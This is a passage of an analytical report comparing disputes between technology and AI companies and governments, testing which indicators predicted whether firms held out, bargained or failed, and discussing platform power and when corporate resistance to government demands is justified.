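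| Meta, Canada, 2023 | $730 billion | Medium | Low | Low | No record | Little | Held out |
| Anthropic, Pentagon, February 2026 | $380 billion | Low | High | Medium | $3.1 million | Wrote the disputed limits | Held out |
| Anthropic, export controls, June 2026 | $1 trillion | Low | High | Medium | $3.1 million | Little | Failed |
| Nvidia, United States, 2025 | $2.7 trillion | High | Medium | High | Under $1 million | Little | Bargained |
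| Nvidia, China, 2025 | $4.3 trillion | High | Medium | Low | No record | Little | Failed |
| X, Britain and EU, 2026 | $230 billion (with xAI) | Low | Low | Low | No comparable figure | Little | Failed |
| **Pairs predicted correctly and wrongly** | 12 and 20 | 10 and 13 | 8 and 14 | 8 and 11 | Too few | Too few | |

The last row compares the 32 pairs of disputes that ended differently. An indicator is right about a pair if the company that scored higher on it did better. Pairs with equal scores count as neither right nor wrong.

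None of the four indicators that could be tested on the pairs predicted the outcome better than chance. Market value predicted the wrong outcome for 20 of the 32 pairs, partly because the companies that held out were among the smallest. If losing the Pentagon as a customer is instead scored as a failure in the Pentagon dispute, market value was right for 16 of 29 pairs, which is still little better than chance.

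Government dependence on a company was a poor predictor for a different reason. In most of these disputes, the officials making the demand did not use the company's product, as when Australia's treasurer dealt with Facebook. When officials did use the product, as at the Pentagon, they accepted months of disruption to get rid of it.

Political spending is almost impossible to test as a predictor. Australia's and Canada's lobbying registers show who lobbies but not how much they spend. The figure must also come from before the dispute, because companies may spend more once a dispute begins. Nvidia spent under $1 million on lobbying in the United States in 2024 and $4.9 million in 2025, when it was fighting the ban on the H20.

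The column on rules barely varies, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed. Companies mostly use their influence over standards before a dispute begins, so open confrontations are the wrong place to look for it.

### Rival explanations

Other features of a dispute might matter more than the size of the company. The table below gives a yes or no for five of them, and the last row shows how many results each would have predicted. A company should be more likely to fail if it faces its home government, if officials agree with one another, or if a rival can replace it, and less likely if it can leave the market without losing much or if its users help it.

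| Dispute | Home government | Cheap to leave | Users helped | Officials united | Rival ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant and Alibaba, China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Google, Australia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Bargained |
| Meta, Australia | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Bargained |
| Google, Canada | No | No | No | No | Yes | Bargained |
| Meta, Canada | No | Yes | No | No | No | Held out |
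| Anthropic, Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Held out |
| Anthropic, export controls | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| Nvidia, United States | Yes | No | No | No | No | Bargained |
| Nvidia, China | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| X, Britain and EU | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| **Results matched, out of ten** | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | |

Unity among officials predicted the outcome best, plausibly because a company that faces divided officials can look for an ally among them. Canada's Conservatives opposed their country's news law, while both main parties in Australia supported theirs. Trump's advisers disagreed about selling chips to China.

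Government unity matches eight of the ten results, but if all eleven indicators were useless, at least one would still do that well about half the time. The rating for the Pentagon dispute also relies on hindsight. On 27 February the president and the defence secretary wanted the same thing. Disagreement within the government became visible in April, when the White House looked for a way to use Mythos, and again in September, when Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and Michael replied the next day that it was still a supply chain risk (Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). If the dispute is rated on what was visible in February, unity matches only seven results.

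Unity within a government can also mean agreement on what to do or agreement on who should do it. During the June controls, the national cyber director thought the Treasury had become too involved (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). That dispute was about who should handle the matter, and it gave Anthropic no ally who wanted the controls lifted without fixes.

Comparisons that hold some factors constant are more informative than the totals. Anthropic faced the same administration twice in four months, with the same chief executive and much the same technology. In February the government could take away a customer, and in June it could take away the company's best products worldwide. Meta could give up news in Canada and lose little, while Google could not. Ant needed regulators' permission to list its shares and to lend.

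In Emerson's terms, these cases were decided by how much the company depended on the government, but the six indicators in the first table mostly measure the government's dependence on the company. It would be useful to add the share of a company's revenue that a given authority could stop within a month, and how soon a court could intervene. That share would have been about 1% for the Pentagon's own contract and far higher for the June controls. The idea comes from the same ten cases, so only new disputes can test it.

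Even a good measure of a company's capacity to resist would not predict whether it chooses to, because two chief executives with the same balance sheet might decide differently. Anthropic's contract was small, but Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from every business affiliated with the Pentagon. Amodei refused anyway, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

### Users as political allies

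The number of users is the worst predictor in the table, although a well-developed theory explains why it should matter. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) describes "platform power", which some companies have because many people use them every day. According to this theory, politicians avoid rules that would take away a service their voters like, even when the company spends little on lobbying and nobody fears losing investment.

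Uber, the ride-hailing company, openly mobilised its passengers against regulation in the United States. When a city proposed a rule it disliked, Uber often added a button to its app that let passengers send objections to the city government. Consumers usually don't organise because each of them loses too little. The button solved that problem and let Uber write the message. In 2020, Uber and similar companies spent over $200 million on a California ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees, and about 59% of voters approved it.

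Uber failed in Denmark and left in 2017. Taxi companies argued that its prices depended on drivers evading tax, and the country's largest union paid for comic videos about a character called Poul Uberman, whose mother-in-law's nursing home suffered from the lost tax revenue. The videos had over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Uber did better in the United States because the dispute there led people to think as consumers who wanted cheap rides, while Danes thought as citizens who paid for a welfare state.

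The theory also predicts when users won't help a company. Airbnb's customers mostly vote somewhere else, so mayors have regulated it more strictly than Uber. Courts and independent regulators don't need votes. In India in 2015, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service and encouraged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service.

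A similar case arose in AI in March 2023, when Italy's independent data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order excessive, as the theory would predict for an elected politician. The authority allowed ChatGPT back after about four weeks, once OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

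Users gave Anthropic some support in February, when its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. This had no visible effect on the decision of the Pentagon, which does not answer to app users. X's experience fits the theory more closely, because a scandal about sexual images of women and children made people think about Grok as citizens rather than as users.

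Platform power should therefore help a company most when elected politicians threaten a popular consumer service and the harm is hard to see. It should help much less with export controls, court cases or military contracts, where governments have confronted AI developers most directly. Nvidia sells mainly to other companies and has few users to call on for support, although the voters who own its shares may have had a similar effect when Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang.

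Culpepper and Thelen doubt that angry consumers can restrain these companies for long, because consumers forget. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies, the outrage helped to strengthen Europe's privacy law and then faded. Culpepper and Thelen expect any lasting check to come from courts and competition authorities.

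### When resistance is justified

A company that can refuse an abusive order can often refuse a sensible safety rule by the same means, and the Pentagon dispute shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic in the Washington appeals court included 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Most had no stake in Anthropic's profits, which suggests that its resistance served interests beyond its own.

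*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the opposing view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But armed forces that depend on a supplier need to know that it won't restrict lawful operations, and Thayer thinks Judge Lin gave this too little weight. Elected governments are supposed to decide how armies fight, and a developer that could impose its own limits on armies would share that power without being elected.

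Both sides agree that Anthropic was free to say no and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. They disagree about the penalties that followed, especially the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other defence contractors. Withdrawing an order because a product no longer suits is ordinary purchasing, but using the purchase to damage the rest of a supplier's business is closer to punishment and would frighten other suppliers who might have honest doubts about safety.

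The June controls look different because they responded to a legitimate concern, a weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model. Government testers found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, and a company strong enough to ignore the order could have put the models back online before the fixes were good enough. The case for the order would have been stronger if the government had immediately applied the same test to other models with the same weakness.

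To separate the two kinds of resistance, it helps to ask whether a published law supports the demand, whether similar companies face the same rule, whether an independent court can review it, and whether the penalty is in proportion to the offence. The British action on Grok does well on all four criteria. The action against Ant does badly on the last two, although limits on its lending were reasonable.

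A researcher could record the answers for each dispute and score resistance to lawful and unlawful demands separately. The scores would have to stay provisional for years. Judge Lin ruled against the government's order six months after it was issued, the appeals court reached a different conclusion under another law a month later, and a rehearing could change the appeals court's conclusion.

How a company resists also matters, and an observer can judge it sooner. Anthropic went to court, where a judge could rule against it, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Facebook blocked Australians from news on its platform until the government agreed to amend the bill. If an AI developer withdrew a model that hospitals relied on, patients would suffer for a dispute they had no part in.
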